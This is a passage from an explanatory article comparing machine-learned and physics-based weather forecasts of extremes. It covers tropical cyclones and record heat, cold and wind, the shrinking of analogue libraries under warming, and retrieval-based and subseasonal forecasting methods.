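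FourCastNet is an early design, and newer networks produce many possible outcomes instead of one. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these newer networks with ECMWF's physical ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN, also known as WeatherNext 2, forecast storm position better than the physical ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms that could be scored in 2025. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately.

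But FGN's peak winds were too weak, while the physical ensemble's were within 10 percent of the reference. Even after further training on ECMWF's more accurate analyses, the distribution of FGN's storm strengths stayed close to that of ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. FGN's forecasts inherit errors from the data it was trained on, as El Niño forecasts do from simulated libraries.

Learned models can also predict unusual storm tracks poorly. Pangu-Weather, another learned model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall between 2020 and 2024. It did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

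### Record heat, cold and wind

Category 5 storms are too rare for a large statistical test, but local weather records are common. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 to find the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind at each grid point for each calendar month. They collected the cases from 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast.

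Across all days, the learned models mostly outperformed HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES was better at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if a soft limit held the forecasts near values in their training data. They also tended to miss the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same reanalysis, so combining them would help less than if they missed different events.

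Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that the comparison was unfair. A network trained to minimise squared error, as GraphCast was, produces forecasts close to the average of all possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which leads towards the median instead. HRES forecasts one physically possible outcome. An average or a median seldom reaches a record, even when the chance of one is considerable.

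This explains why the networks' forecasts are too mild, but perhaps not why HRES came closer to the outcome than GraphCast did. Suppose the old record is 38 degrees, and tomorrow has a 20 percent chance of reaching 40 and an 80 percent chance of reaching 35. A forecast of the average, 36, never predicts a record, and it is wrong by 4 degrees on the days that reach 40. A single run picked at random predicts some records, but on those days it is right one time in five and otherwise wrong by 5 degrees, a larger typical error of about 4.5. HRES must therefore either have had better information about those days or have run warmer in general. Zhang and colleagues did find that it predicted slightly too many heat records at short range.

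Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They compared two Google DeepMind networks, FGN and the earlier GenCast, with the physical ensemble, both with and without a standard statistical correction. They tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, with the records again taken from 1979 to 2017.

| Ensemble | Improvement in forecasting whether a record would fall, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed ÷ records forecast |
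|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The physical ensemble missed more than a third of the records completely. Correcting the ensemble using past errors removed most of these misses but made it forecast too many records. The networks forecast nearly the right number of records.

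*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It compared how much information single forecasts contain about extremes, and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings. The ranking hardly changed for record-breaking events. Zhang and colleagues were therefore right that a learned model's single forecast is a poor guide to records as it stands, but the evidence favours learned ensembles for heat. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind. Their results also concern local records, and a place that has never reached 40 degrees can still have analogues in places that have. Storms stronger than any in the training data had no analogues anywhere, and FourCastNet failed on them.

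### Old analogues in a warmer climate

In a steady climate, new temperature records should become rarer as the period of observation lengthens, and there should be about as many heat records as cold ones. Zhang and colleagues counted 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold ones in 2020, a ratio of nearly five to one. The counts include neighbouring grid points in the same heatwave, such as the one in Siberia early that year, so there were fewer separate events than records. The imbalance still shows that the atmosphere is leaving its old range mainly on the warm side.

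Warming reduces the number of usable analogues well before temperatures break records. Suppose the average temperature has risen by half a standard deviation of its day-to-day variation and nothing else has changed. The table compares the number of close temperature matches in an old library with the number in an equally long library from today's climate, assuming that temperatures follow a bell curve.

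| Today's temperature, compared with today's climate | Matches in the old library |
|---|---|
| Average | 88% as many |
| Two standard deviations warmer | 32% as many |
| Three standard deviations warmer | 20% as many |
| Two standard deviations colder | 240% as many |

The old library loses the most matches on the hot days when people most need a forecast, and it has more than enough matches for cold days.

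One remedy is to subtract the warming before searching for analogues, as Landsberg and colleagues did with their climate simulations. This restores the number of matches but assumes that a warmer world has the same weather at a higher temperature. Air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so two days with the same pattern of winds can bring different amounts of rain. The old day is then a misleading analogue, and adding more days like it to the record won't correct the error.

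The other remedy is to use only recent years. The length of the library matters more in low-dimensional systems, where analogues work best, so dropping old years harms forecasts most in those systems.

Neural networks may handle unprecedented states better than an analogue search does. Sun and colleagues cite a finding by Rackow and co-workers that short-range skill is fairly robust under climate change, which would make sense if the way a patch of atmosphere changes over six hours depends little on the decade. But Zhang and colleagues report that learned models tend to get worse as the forecast year moves further from the training years.

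### Searching the record at forecast time

A trained network stores what it has learned in its adjustable numbers and doesn't use the record again. Some models for time series add a search step, an approach known as *retrieval*. The model searches a library for stretches similar to the latest stretch of the series. It then gives the network these stretches, what followed them, and the latest data, and the network learns how much weight to put on the retrieved material.

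Retrieval can help with rare events because a search can find something that happened only once or twice, while a network may learn little from it, since training on average error favours common patterns. Wan's laser forecast, which ended with a stretch copied from the old record, was an early example of retrieval done by hand. Forecasters can also add new data to a library immediately, without retraining the network.

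The benefit depends on the weight. Suppose the network's typical error is 1 degree, the retrieved forecast's is 2, and the two errors are unrelated. If the retrieved forecast has a weight w, the error of the combination is

√[(1 − w)² × 1² + w² × 2²]

The best weight here is one fifth, which gives an error of 0.89 degrees. Above two fifths, the combination is worse than the network alone, and equal weights give an error of 1.12 degrees. In practice the gain will usually be smaller, because the network and the library come from the same record and tend to be wrong on the same days.

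Drift can also make the search increase the error instead of reducing it. Suppose the network learned to use a weight of one fifth, and the retrieved stretches later become 3 degrees too cool on average because the climate has warmed. The error then rises to 1.08. False neighbours have the same effect, as does a very noisy series, where the closest stretches may resemble the present by chance.

Past data can improve even the best models' forecasts two to six weeks ahead. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) used the historical record each time they made a forecast, but did not search it for matching weather. One part of their method learns corrections from the model's own old forecasts and chooses which past periods to learn from. The other part blends the forecast with recent observations and the seasonal average. They retrained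 both parts every day so the corrections could adapt to changes in the climate or the model.

Their entry came first for every variable and range in the autumn 2025 round of a competition run by ECMWF, ahead of 34 other teams. For rainfall, the physical models of six forecasting centres did worse than climatology, even after routine corrections. Their entry scored 0.06 to 0.07 on a scale where climatology scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. Past weather therefore helped somewhat, but no method could predict much of the rainfall three or four weeks ahead.

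A model that uses retrieval can limit the effect of poor matches by giving less weight to retrieved stretches of past weather that are less similar to the current state. The retrieved stretches then contribute to the forecast on an ordinary day, but when there is no close match, the forecast depends almost entirely on the rule the network has learned.
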